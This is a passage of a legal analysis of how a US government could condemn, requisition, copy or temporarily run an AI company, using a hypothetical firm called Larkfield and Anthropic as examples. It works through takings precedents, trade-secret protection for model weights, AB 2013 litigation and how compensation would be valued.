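The Raiders also objected that the city could take only property within its borders. The court doubted that this limit applied to intangible property, which has no permanent location. Even if it did, the team was tied to Oakland, its principal place of business and the official site of its home games. An AI company could expect a similar answer if it stored its weights in several states. Moving the weights and the business before the case starts might work better. Axley's *Throwing the Challenge Flag* contrasts the Raiders case with that of the Baltimore Colts, who moved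 to Indianapolis in 1984 before Maryland could act on its threat to condemn the team. A company trying to escape the federal government would have to leave the country, and export controls might prevent it from taking its weights.

Chief Justice Rose Bird reluctantly agreed with the judgment but called the power Oakland claimed "virtually without limit." She asked whether a city could condemn a concert promoter's business, including his contracts with rock stars, to stop him moving elsewhere. She was particularly worried about the players' contracts, and doubted that a city could take over a person's employment as easily as it buys land. A government that condemned an AI company may acquire little, since the engineers could still quit.

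The trial court eventually ruled against Oakland on three separate grounds: the plan was not a public use, it violated federal antitrust law, and it violated the Constitution's commerce clause, which limits states' interference with the national economy. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on the commerce clause alone in *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1985).

The court reasoned that the National Football League is a joint venture whose teams share television and ticket income, so each team depends on the others' stadiums and owners. If one city could hold a team in place permanently, every stadium negotiation in the country would change. Oakland replied that it was merely entering the football market as a buyer, but ordinary buyers need a willing seller, and the city was using a sovereign power to force a sale. The court called the plan "the precise brand of parochial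 meddling" that the commerce clause exists to prevent, and said that any restriction on moving teams should come from Congress.

The ruling would not help Larkfield against the department, because the commerce clause limits the states while giving power to Congress. It would be more useful to an AI company that California tried to condemn to stop it from moving to Texas. California could argue that the court left open whether a city may use eminent domain to keep a business that isn't part of an interdependent league, and that an AI company doesn't share revenue with its rivals. But a court would probably still find a burden on the national economy, because the company's customers are all over the country.

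### Using patents and copyrighted works without a license

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use some intellectual property without the owner's permission. If an agency uses a patented invention, or has a contractor use it on the government's behalf, the owner cannot stop the use and can only sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation." A similar rule covers copyrighted works. The government does not have to negotiate first or declare an emergency.

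Officials have used the possibility of overriding a patent as a bargaining tool. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, they threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill.

Patent owners may have a right to compensation only under this statute. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that they could not bring a constitutional takings claim when the government infringes their patents, and the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" in 2018. Musser concludes that the courts have not settled whether the Takings Clause protects patents.

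Section 1498 would help the department use some of Larkfield's technology. Another contractor could build a model for the military using Larkfield's patented training methods. The department could also copy Larkfield's software if it already had a copy.

But section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, which are the main legal protection for weights. It also does not require anyone to hand anything over. This rarely matters for patents, because the patent office publishes them and an engineer can build the invention from the published document. An engineer who read everything Larkfield had published would still not have the weights. Even if courts decided that copyright protects weights, section 1498 would excuse the government for making copies but would not give it a right to obtain the first copy.

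The department might try to avoid the problem by imitating the model. Musser describes "distillation," which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one to recreate much of its behavior for far less money. The department could send Larkfield's service several million questions and train its own model on the answers. If Larkfield's contract forbids this, Larkfield would have an ordinary contract claim and would have to prove its losses. The smaller model would probably be worse at the hardest tasks, which may be the ones the department cares about.

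### Whether a copy takes anything

If the department copies the weights, Larkfield still has its own set and can serve every customer as before, so the department could argue that it has taken nothing.

Much of the value of a secret is the right to exclude others from it, and courts have found takings where an owner lost little besides that right. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking where California let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, even though the farmers kept their land and went on farming it. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that Nixon had lost property when a law took his papers, mainly because he could no longer exclude others from them, even though the law guaranteed him access.

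How strong Larkfield's claim is would depend on what the department does with its copy.

| Use of the copy | What Larkfield loses | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| The department runs it on its own secure servers | A customer, and the power to refuse some uses | *Cedar Point*: the owner had to share access |
| The department gives it to a rival contractor | Its technical lead over that rival | *Monsanto*: the agency used one firm's data to help its competitors |
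| The department publishes it | The trade secret itself | *Philip Morris v. Reilly*: the law threatened to reveal tobacco formulas |

Even in the first row, Larkfield probably has the better argument. The department would be acquiring a specific asset and using it in a military program, which is close to what Merrill calls a taking for public use. The department could fairly reply that it has taken only the equivalent of a license, but it would then owe less compensation, not none.

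The department would still need a statute to take the copy. It could instead try placing a rated order under the DPA for the weights as a product. Larkfield would object that it sells answers from a hosted model and has never sold the weights, so the order is for an item it does not supply. A company that already delivers weights to some customers could not make that objection. Larkfield could also argue that Congress let the DPA's requisition title lapse, so a court should not find the same power in the priorities title.

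### Taking control without taking the company

A government could take control of a company by condemning only the shares that carry most of the votes. Suppose a company called Larkfield has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold 12 million special shares with ten votes each. The founders' special shares carry 120 million of the 220 million votes, so condemning those shares would be enough.

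| What the government acquires | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| All the ordinary shares | 89% | 45% |
| The founders' special shares | 11% | 55% |
| The special shares, if they lose their extra votes on transfer | 11% | 11% |
| 112 million newly issued ordinary shares | 50% | 34% |

The government could take every ordinary share and still be outvoted by the founders, who hold special shares. It would do far better to condemn those special shares, for which it would have to pay the founders but not the outside investors.

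The third row shows a possible obstacle. Many technology companies' charters convert founders' shares into ordinary ones when anyone outside a small group acquires them. If Larkfield had such a clause and a court treated condemnation as a transfer, control would pass from the founders to the ordinary shareholders instead of the government. Congress could override the clause in the law authorizing the taking, though the other shareholders might argue that this took something from them too.

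Congress can also force a change of ownership without acquiring anything. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. TikTok claimed this was a taking, but a federal appeals court disagreed, partly because the company had not shown that the law would destroy all the value of its property. The Supreme Court later upheld the law in a ruling about free speech. A similar law could require Larkfield's founders to sell to owners the government found acceptable. It would be harder to justify against Americans, because Congress passed the TikTok law out of fear that a foreign adversary could control the app.

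A president who put an official in charge of a company without taking its shares would be seizing its operations, which involves other statutes and the steel seizure case.

### California's training data law

Governments also demand information from AI companies, and at some point such a demand can become a taking. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the training data for the generative AI systems they offer to the public. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no exemption for trade secrets, though it does exempt defense systems that only federal agencies can use.

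Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company published a limited summary the next day and argued that the law required more.

*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) divides xAI's takings claim into two. The bolder claim is that the law is a "per se" taking, meaning an outright appropriation for which the state must always pay. Hattingh doubts this, partly because publication would destroy a secret without transferring it to anyone. That reasoning fits takings law, which developed around property that the government could occupy or carry away, but it is odd when applied to secrets, because a company is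 worse off if everyone knows its secret than if only the government does.

The more conventional claim is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking. Courts judge such claims by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

- how much money the rule costs the owner
- whether it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based its investment
- the character of what the government did, including the public purpose

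Hattingh thinks xAI's case is weak on the second factor because a company entering a new industry should have expected new rules. But the law also covers systems released as far back as 2022, which weakens Hattingh's argument because developers cannot withdraw a past release to avoid the duty.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. xAI had not identified any particular secret that the summary would reveal. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), it had written about AI companies in general and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. The judge criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI reports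 that the court had not published a decision by November 28, and that one judge had asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

The same court had already ruled on an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report how they set prices. The law lets Oregon publish reported trade secrets if the public interest requires it, but the state had never done so. A trial judge found that publication would be a taking. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and rejected the drug makers' challenge to the law as a whole.

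The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. One question in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. If the Court decides they cannot, each new AI regulation could weaken AI companies' protection against the next one.

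A law that made Larkfield publish its weights would be much more vulnerable than AB 2013. Larkfield could identify the secret exactly, and show what it cost to produce and that publication would destroy it. It could rely on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have revealed cigarette makers' ingredients. But the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure destroyed the property completely, while the other applied the *Penn Central* factors.

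Musser suggests that legislators could protect disclosure laws by letting companies claim compensation, for example through arbitration. Courts would then be less likely to strike down the whole law, but the public might have to pay for the disclosed information.

### Senator Sanders's 50 percent stake

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies through what he called a "one-time 50 percent tax." He argued that the companies had built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth.

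Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the plan would be a taking even if Sanders calls it a tax. Shares are private property, he argues, and the government must pay for property even when it takes only part of it, such as half a house. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid paying compensation, a city could take someone's home and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin also stresses that Sanders wants the government to gain control of the companies, whereas an ordinary tax only raises money.

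Sanders's defenders could answer that courts have almost never treated a tax as a taking, however heavy. Merrill calls this exception the most glaring anomaly in takings law, because the Supreme Court has never properly explained it. A special tax on AI companies equal to half their market value would be extraordinary, but judges have had little interest in deciding when a tax is too high. If Congress can demand the money, it is not obvious why it couldn't accept shares instead.

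Suppose Larkfield's 112 million shares are worth $500 each, or $56 billion in total. A cash tax of half that value would cost the shareholders $28 billion. If Larkfield instead issued 112 million new shares to the government, each existing share would fall to about $250, and the shareholders would again lose $28 billion, even though the company would keep all its chips, weights and cash.

The reply works best for a tax that companies can pay in cash or shares. It works less well for Sanders's version, which demands a particular asset from particular companies so that the government can use the votes. That demand is close to Merrill's own definition of a taking. The defenders could drop the votes and keep the money, but then the government would not get the control that Sanders also wants. Larkfield's case is awkward for both sides, since the new shares would carry only 34 percent of the votes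 and the founders would still have 36 percent.

Calling the plan a tax would create another constitutional problem. Congress must divide a "direct" tax on property among the states in proportion to their populations, which would be absurd for a tax on a few companies concentrated in California. Congress could try to avoid this by taxing the privilege of doing AI business as a corporation, which the Supreme Court accepted for an early corporate income tax in 1911. It is unclear whether the Court would accept this approach for a tax on half a company's value.

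Somin therefore has the better argument against the plan as Sanders described it, but not against every tax of the same size. The government could also negotiate for shares, as it did with Intel. Negotiating raises different legal questions because the company agrees.

### Land for data center power lines

Eminent domain sometimes works in AI companies' favor. Their data centers need new power lines, which often must cross land whose owners don't want to sell. States commonly let utilities condemn the strips of land they need, a power AI companies don't have themselves. Walayat cites examples in Georgia and Pennsylvania. The United States has more than 3,000 data centers and another 1,500 in development, and seven in ten Americans oppose having one built in their community.

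Landowners usually argue that a line to a private data center is not a public use. Federal courts would give them little help after *Kelo*, so they mostly have to rely on state law. The supreme courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma do not allow property to be taken for another private party purely for economic development. In Texas, a private company that claims eminent domain power as a common carrier must show that its project will serve the public and not only the company itself.

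Whether a court allows land to be taken for a power line often depends on who else will use the electricity. The supreme courts of South Dakota and Vermont allowed power companies to take land because the lines would supply some customers in the state or make its grid more reliable. In 1984, Mississippi's supreme court rejected a taking for a line into Louisiana that would have served no one in Mississippi.

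Suppose a utility plans a 40-mile power line across 60 farms. A new data center will use 80 percent of the power, and two nearby towns will use the rest. The utility would probably win an eminent domain case in most states, because the towns benefit and the line strengthens the grid. A farmer would have a better chance of stopping a separate three-mile branch that served only the data center. The utility could improve its case by connecting the branch to the wider network, even if only the data center needed it.

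## Compensation: what a taking would cost

The government would owe just compensation whether it took a copy of Larkfield's weights, took its shares, or ran its business for a year. The amount is hard to predict because courts developed the rules in cases about farmland, tugboats and laundries, and most of an AI company's value lies in things that hardly anyone has bought or sold.

### What the owner lost

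Compensation is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes stated the principle behind it in 1910: the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained."

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court limited compensation to value that could pass to another owner, which excludes sentimental attachment and unusual personal needs.

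If the department saves $5 billion by copying Larkfield's model instead of building its own, Larkfield can't claim any of that saving. Even if its founders resisted the department on ethical grounds, they can't claim for their distress at seeing the model used in weapons, because their principles wouldn't raise the price a buyer would pay for the model.

If similar property is often sold, courts rely on its market price. Otherwise they have to estimate the price in an imagined sale, which the Court in *Kimball* called "a guess, as well informed as possible." Chips have an active rental market, and listed shares trade every day. But AI companies rarely sell copies of their best models' weights, so a court would have to guess what a copy was worth.

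### Prices that the government drove up

In March 1942, a man named Cors bought a worn-out 47-year-old tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He spent about $5,700 on repairs and did some of the work himself. In October the government requisitioned the tug to heat fuel oil for warships and offered him $9,000. The Court of Claims valued the tug at $15,500 and attributed $5,000 of that to the wartime boom in shipping and the government's need for vessels.

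In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay "hold-up value," the increase in price "which its demand alone has created." The owner could still claim for his repairs and for any general rise in prices. The Supreme Court set aside the award because the Court of Claims had not separated these amounts from the effect of the government's demand.

The exclusion covers only the government's own effect on the market for what it takes. If the military rented so many AI chips that the price rose from $2 to $3 an hour, and the government then requisitioned some, it would owe $2 an hour. The government would owe $3 if demand from private AI companies had raised the price instead. Because private companies rent most AI chips, the *Cors* rule would probably save the government little today.

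The government can also push a price down. If officials threatened to seize Larkfield and its shares fell from $500 to $350, they might want to pay $350. In a 1961 case about land, the Supreme Court said the government may not benefit from a drop in value caused by the prospect of the taking. Larkfield would have more trouble getting $500 if its shares fell because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk, since the government could argue that the label was unrelated to the later taking.

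### When the government borrows a business

In November 1942, the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who were the main shareholders stayed in charge of operations. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve the public until the army left in March 1946.

A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776 for unusual damage to the plant, but nothing for its lost customers. The Supreme Court upheld the rent and, by 5 to 4, ruled that the government also had to pay whatever the temporary use of the customer relationships was worth. The dissenters objected that the army had no use for those customers.

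These relationships are part of a business's "going-concern value," its worth beyond its physical assets. When the government buys a building outright, it normally owes nothing for this value, because the owner can take the business elsewhere. But the Kimball family could not sensibly open a second laundry while waiting to get the first one back, so the government owed them for it. The government also owes going-concern value when it takes a business, such as a waterworks, to keep running it.

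Larkfield owns its offices and rents nearly everything else, so almost all of its value is going-concern value. If the government took over the hosted service and kept it running, it would have to pay for that value as well as the desks and buildings.

Larkfield would still need solid evidence that a buyer would pay for its customer relationships. The laundry had valued its physical property at about $650,000 and earned about $39,000 a year. The government pointed out that this was a return of only 6 percent, which the plant and machinery alone might explain. An AI company that loses money has no profit beyond what its physical property would explain. But the Court accepted that a business can lose money and still have valuable customers, and suggested using its revenue as evidence.

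*Kimball* also leaves a company largely uncompensated for sales it loses after a temporary taking ends. The Court limited what the owner could recover for its customers to the value of controlling them temporarily. If Larkfield could not train a new model for a year, its rivals might overtake it permanently, but a year's compensation would not cover the sales it lost after that year.

Whether the government owes moving costs depends on how much of a lease it takes. When it took a year's use of space that General Motors was leasing, the company had to clear out its goods and tear down its storage bins. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that those costs could count towards a fair rent. A year later, it refused to count moving costs where the government had taken the whole of a lease. The government might therefore owe Larkfield something for moving a training run if it took the company's leased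 chips for six months, but might not if it took them for the rest of the lease.

### Losses under government control

AI companies often spend more than they earn, so someone has to bear the losses while the government runs them. The main precedent comes from May 1943, when the government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. Mine officials had to act as government agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property."

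The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 in just over five months of government control. The Court of Claims attributed $2,241.26 of that loss to the government, mostly because of higher payments to miners, and awarded the company that amount. The Supreme Court upheld the award by 5 to 4 in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), but the five justices in the majority did not agree on the reason.

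Four justices thought whoever runs a business should keep its profits and bear its losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote. He thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused, and warned of "disastrous consequences" if it took over companies that had been losing money for years.

Larkfield is that kind of company. Its 50,000 chips cost $876 million a year at $2 an hour each, but its service would bring in only $526 million even if it ran at full capacity day and night. On the four justices' view, a government that ran Larkfield for a year would bear a loss of at least $350 million, excluding staff costs. On Reed's view, it would owe nothing for losses that Larkfield would have made anyway. Courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning behind a divided decision, so they would probably follow Reed's.

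### Customers and lenders who go unpaid

When the government diverts a company's output, others lose money too. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, the buyer whose steel the government had requisitioned claimed a loss of $990,000. The Supreme Court worried that upholding the claim would require the government to pay for an "appalling number" of other contracts that the war had made impossible to perform.

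*International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) had the opposite outcome. A power company at Niagara Falls had a canal that could divert 10,000 cubic feet of water per second, and a paper mill had the right to draw 730 of them. In December 1917, the government requisitioned all the electricity the canal could produce and told the power company to take the mill's water. The mill got no water from February to November 1918, at a direct cost of $304,685.

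The government told the power company to sell the electricity to other private firms and argued that it had taken nothing from the mill. The Supreme Court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. The mill's right to the water was real estate under New York law, whereas the steel buyer had only a company's promise, which the government prevented the company from keeping.

Most of Larkfield's customers are in the same position as the steel buyer. A hospital that has paid for a year of fast service has a contract with Larkfield but owns no share of its chips. If the department took Larkfield's full capacity, the hospital would have no claim against the government, and section 707 of the DPA would protect Larkfield from a suit for damages.

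An ordinary lender is in a similar position. If Larkfield lost its income and could not repay a bank, the bank's loss would be a side effect of the taking. The bank would have a stronger claim to compensation if its loan was secured by the property taken. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court ordered compensation for suppliers with legal claims on unfinished boats, because the government had taken the boats and made those claims worthless.

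A customer can also win compensation if the government takes over its contract instead of merely preventing performance. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), a company had a contract to buy a new ship for well below its market price. The government took over the contract and got the ship at the contract price. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the company's contract rights and owed their full value.

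Suppose Larkfield has reserved 10,000 chips for six months at $2 an hour each, and the market price has risen to $2.50. If the government takes over the reservation and pays the cloud provider the $2 rate, it owes Larkfield the difference, about $22 million. If it instead orders the provider to serve a navy contractor, Larkfield may get nothing. The chips and the work would be the same in both cases, so officials could save money by writing the order the second way.

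### Whether a DPA order is a taking

A rated order under the DPA looks like an ordinary purchase, with a price and a delivery date, but the supplier may not want to sell. In *Liggett & Myers Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1927), the Supreme Court considered a compulsory First World War navy order for tobacco. The company had accepted the order with conditions and wanted interest for late payment, which the government generally owed on a taking but not on a contract.

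The Court ruled for the company. It held that the order was a command and that accepting it was only "the expression of purpose to obey." The government had therefore taken the tobacco by eminent domain.

Larkfield could argue that a rated order is a command too, because willfully refusing one is a crime. The government could reply that the law behind the tobacco order let the president seize the factory if the company refused, whereas the DPA does not. It could also compare a rated order to railroads' old duty to carry everyone's goods at reasonable rates, which regulates a business without taking it. Larkfield has the better argument if it objected and obeyed only to avoid punishment. If it negotiated the terms and signed willingly, a court would probably treat the order as a contract.

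Whether there was a taking may make little difference to what the government owes. After the Second World War, nine plaintiffs complained that the government had paid too little for their raw silk. The U.S. Court of Claims (1948) found that the principal amounts paid were just compensation, though it could not entirely avoid deciding whether the government had taken the silk. If the department pays Larkfield's normal price on time for priority service, Larkfield has little more to claim.

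The answer matters more when there is no normal price. If the department ordered Larkfield to drop its usage limits, it would offer the price of the restricted service. Larkfield could say that it would charge far more for unrestricted use, or would not sell it at all. A court that found a taking would have to work out what a willing seller would have charged.

Some orders hurt a company without being takings. During the First World War, the government pooled shipments of coal, and one shipper complained that it received credit for its coal late, after prices had fallen. In *Atwater & Co. v. United States* (1927), the Supreme Court held that this delay was not a taking. Customers whose requests to Larkfield were delayed by a rated order would face the same obstacle to a takings claim.

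An order to stop training a model could also cost the government nothing. In 1942, a federal board closed nonessential gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. Officials did not occupy the mines or use the equipment, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to compensation. If the government ordered Larkfield to stop a training run but left its chips alone, the government would rely on this case to argue that it owed nothing. Larkfield might lose far more from that order than from one that gave the department priority at the usual price.

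### What three demands on Larkfield would cost

The estimates below use the same figures as the earlier examples: 112 million shares at $500 each, one cent per request and $2 per chip per hour.

| What the government gets | Main assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Priority service | The usual price for 15,000 requests a minute in working hours | $17 million a year |
| A copy of the weights, low estimate | Larkfield loses only the department's business, for two years | $11.5 million |
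| A copy of the weights, high estimate | The secret gets out and Larkfield loses half its value | $28 billion |
| The hosted service for a year | Rent equals the most the service could earn after paying for its chips | $175 million |
| The founders' special shares | $500 a share, with nothing extra for control | $6 billion |
| The whole company | $500 a share | $56 billion |

Priority service costs the government only what Larkfield bills for it. Larkfield sells the same number of requests at busy times as before, and more at quiet times. If customers cancel because they have to wait, the government doesn't compensate Larkfield for losing them.

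The low estimate for the weights assumes that the department runs its copy on its own secure servers and stops buying the service. Larkfield then loses $1.44 million a month in sales but saves $960,000 a month because it no longer needs 3,000 chips during working hours. Its lost profit is therefore $480,000 a month, or $11.5 million over two years, by which time a newer model has probably replaced this one.

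The high estimate assumes that competitors obtain the weights and Larkfield can no longer charge much for its model. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to the copy. If keeping the weights in a second place created a 2 percent chance of a theft that cost Larkfield $28 billion, a willing seller would want $560 million for that risk alone. The government would call this speculation, so Larkfield would need evidence about the department's security.

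Both sides could also cite the cost of making the model. Training it again on 30,000 chips for nine months would cost about $394 million in chip rental. The government could say that no sensible buyer would pay much more than that for a copy. Larkfield could reply that the chips are useless without the research behind the model, and that a buyer would pay a lot to avoid waiting nine months. If the government took a right to use the copy for any purpose, including giving it to rivals, a court would have good reason to award much more than the cost of training.

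The statute authorizing the taking could settle much of this. If it confined the copy to a secure military system and barred any transfer, the government would be taking something like a limited license. Larkfield could sue again if officials later gave the weights to a contractor.

The government could gain control for much less by taking the founders' shares than by taking the whole company. At $500 each, the founders' shares would cost $6 billion, or $7.5 billion if a court added 25 percent because they carry a majority of the votes. If the other shares then fell by 30 percent because investors expected the government to put defense work before profit, the ordinary shareholders would lose $15 billion, twice the $7.5 billion. They could claim that the government had taken part of their property too, but the government would answer that it had bought only the founders' shares and that the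 fall was a side effect.

### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic was valued at $380 billion when the Pentagon threatened it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Global News reported that investors valued it at $965 billion by late May. The company went public on November 19 at an offering price of $83 a share, and the shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

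The fiscal 2027 defense policy bill would authorize $1.141 trillion, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | Compared with the defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | 33% |
| Late May | $965 billion | 85% |
| November 19 | $1.3 trillion | 114% |

Courts normally value property on the date of the taking, so if the president had waited from February to November, the government would have had to pay more than three times as much.

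Even $1.3 trillion may be too low for the whole company. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*, explains that an earlier estimate of $1.4 trillion, based on $78 a share, was "fully diluted," meaning it counted shares that employees and others may receive later. On the same basis, a price of $97 a share makes Anthropic worth about $1.7 trillion. The government would probably owe between $1.3 trillion and $1.7 trillion, because someone with an option to buy a share at a set price would lose less than the share's full value.

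Before Anthropic's stock offering, the government could have challenged any valuation of the company as guesswork. Euronext carried a report that the valuation depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028. Stan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Now that the shares trade daily, a court can start from a market price and has less need to decide whether the forecast is realistic.

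The market price is unsteady, however. On the first day the shares rose as much as 34 percent above the offering price before closing 17 percent above it, a difference of about $190 billion in the company's total value. A court might average the price over several weeks, ideally weeks before anyone expected a seizure.

Renting Anthropic would be far cheaper than buying it. Doubling its revenue for the first half of the year gives $32.4 billion. If a tenant could keep 20 percent of that after expenses, a fair rent would be about $6.5 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of the purchase price. The government could argue that the rent should be lower still, because the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of that loss came from a one-off charge.

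The shareholders would want something closer to a return on their investment, which at 10 percent of $1.3 trillion would be $130 billion a year. The lower figure fits *Kimball* better, because a tenant pays for what it can earn during the lease, and most of Anthropic's share price reflects profits that investors expect later. Shareholders could respond by citing *General Motors*, in which the Court objected to the government taking only the part of a property it wanted and leaving the owner with a remainder that might be useless.

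Anthropic's special voting shares would be the hardest part to price. They carry no claim on the company's economic value, so the government could argue they are worth almost nothing. Anyone who wanted to run Anthropic would pay a great deal for them, but the founders and the trust hold them under rules that make an ordinary sale unlikely. A low price for these shares would partly support Porcaro's warning that the government could seize control at a discount.

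### How an owner gets paid

A federal district court decides the price in a formal condemnation, often with a jury. An owner bringing an inverse condemnation claim has six years to sue under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides the case without a jury.

A requisition statute may provide for partial payment in the meantime. Cors, for example, could take 75 percent of the $9,000 the government offered for his tug and sue for the rest.

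The money for a final judgment normally comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that Congress created in 1956, so the owner doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve each payment. The fund has no overall limit, although Congress would certainly intervene before the Treasury paid $1.3 trillion from it. In a formal condemnation, the Pentagon would normally need money in its own budget. If it took Larkfield's weights and waited for a lawsuit, the fund would probably pay instead of the Pentagon.

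*Monsanto* followed an old rule that courts should not block an authorized taking if the owner can get compensation later. In a 1912 patent case, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay in advance if the owner has an adequate and reasonably prompt way to recover the money. The Court reaffirmed the rule in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), where a woman with a small graveyard on her farm challenged a Pennsylvania town's requirement that owners of private cemeteries let the public visit during the day. The Court held that an owner has a constitutional claim as soon as the government takes property without paying, but said that courts have no reason to stop the taking as long as the owner can obtain compensation.

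Larkfield could therefore sue for compensation on the day the department copied its weights. If Larkfield sued only for money, the government could not easily avoid paying by arguing that Congress had not authorized the taking. Holmes replied that "The doubt is rather late" when the government tried this argument in *International Paper*, long after it had used the water.

Payment can take many years. The paper mill lost its water in 1918 and won in the Supreme Court in 1931. The government took the tug and the laundry in 1942, and in 1949 the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts to reconsider the price. Owners can receive interest for the delay, but Larkfield might need the money much sooner to train its next model.

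## Taking over the running of a company

A government can run a company without owning it. If an official moves into Larkfield's offices, gives orders to its managers and decides who may use the model, the government has possession and control, but the shareholders still own every share and can expect to get the business back. Owning part of a company doesn't necessarily give a government this control, since a minority shareholder can't tell engineers what to build. President Trump said in October that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that people often use "nationalization" loosely for state control of any kind.

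The United States has usually avoided owning private firms, for fear of cronyism and lost efficiency, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. It has been much more willing to take firms over temporarily. A temporary takeover would be the cheapest way for the department to get control of Larkfield, the fifth demand, because it would owe rent rather than the price of the shares. The department's main problem would be finding a law that allows the takeover.

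### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951, during the Korean War, American steel companies and the steelworkers' union could not agree on a new contract. The union planned to strike when the old contract expired on December 31, but it postponed the strike after President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. In March 1952 the board recommended terms, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

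A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, ordering Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the president of each company to manage its mills for the government. The companies kept collecting and spending money in their own names and could still pay dividends, but Sawyer could set wages and working conditions. He was to return the mills when the national defense no longer required holding them.

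The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Department lawyer Holmes Baldridge claimed that the seizure rested on the president's inherent powers and not on any statute. Judge David Pine rejected the claim and issued an injunction on April 30. An appeals court put the injunction on hold the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, about eight weeks after the seizure.

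Truman had passed over three statutes:

- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to postpone a strike for up to 80 days. The government replied that the wage board had already delayed this one for 99.
- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that did not fill a defense order. He would first have had to place orders under that act and wait for the companies to miss them.
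- The DPA's requisition title, which has since lapsed, let him condemn property. The government called this procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming."

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes but decided against it, and the House rejected one such proposal by more than three to one. Black also held that the president's constitutional power as commander in chief does not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, which he called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers."

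The Court also refused to make the companies wait and sue for money. It agreed with Pine that if the government ran a going business, the losses would be hard or impossible to measure, and it noted doubts about whether owners could recover anything for a seizure that no law authorized. Larkfield would quote this part of the opinion first when it asked for an injunction.

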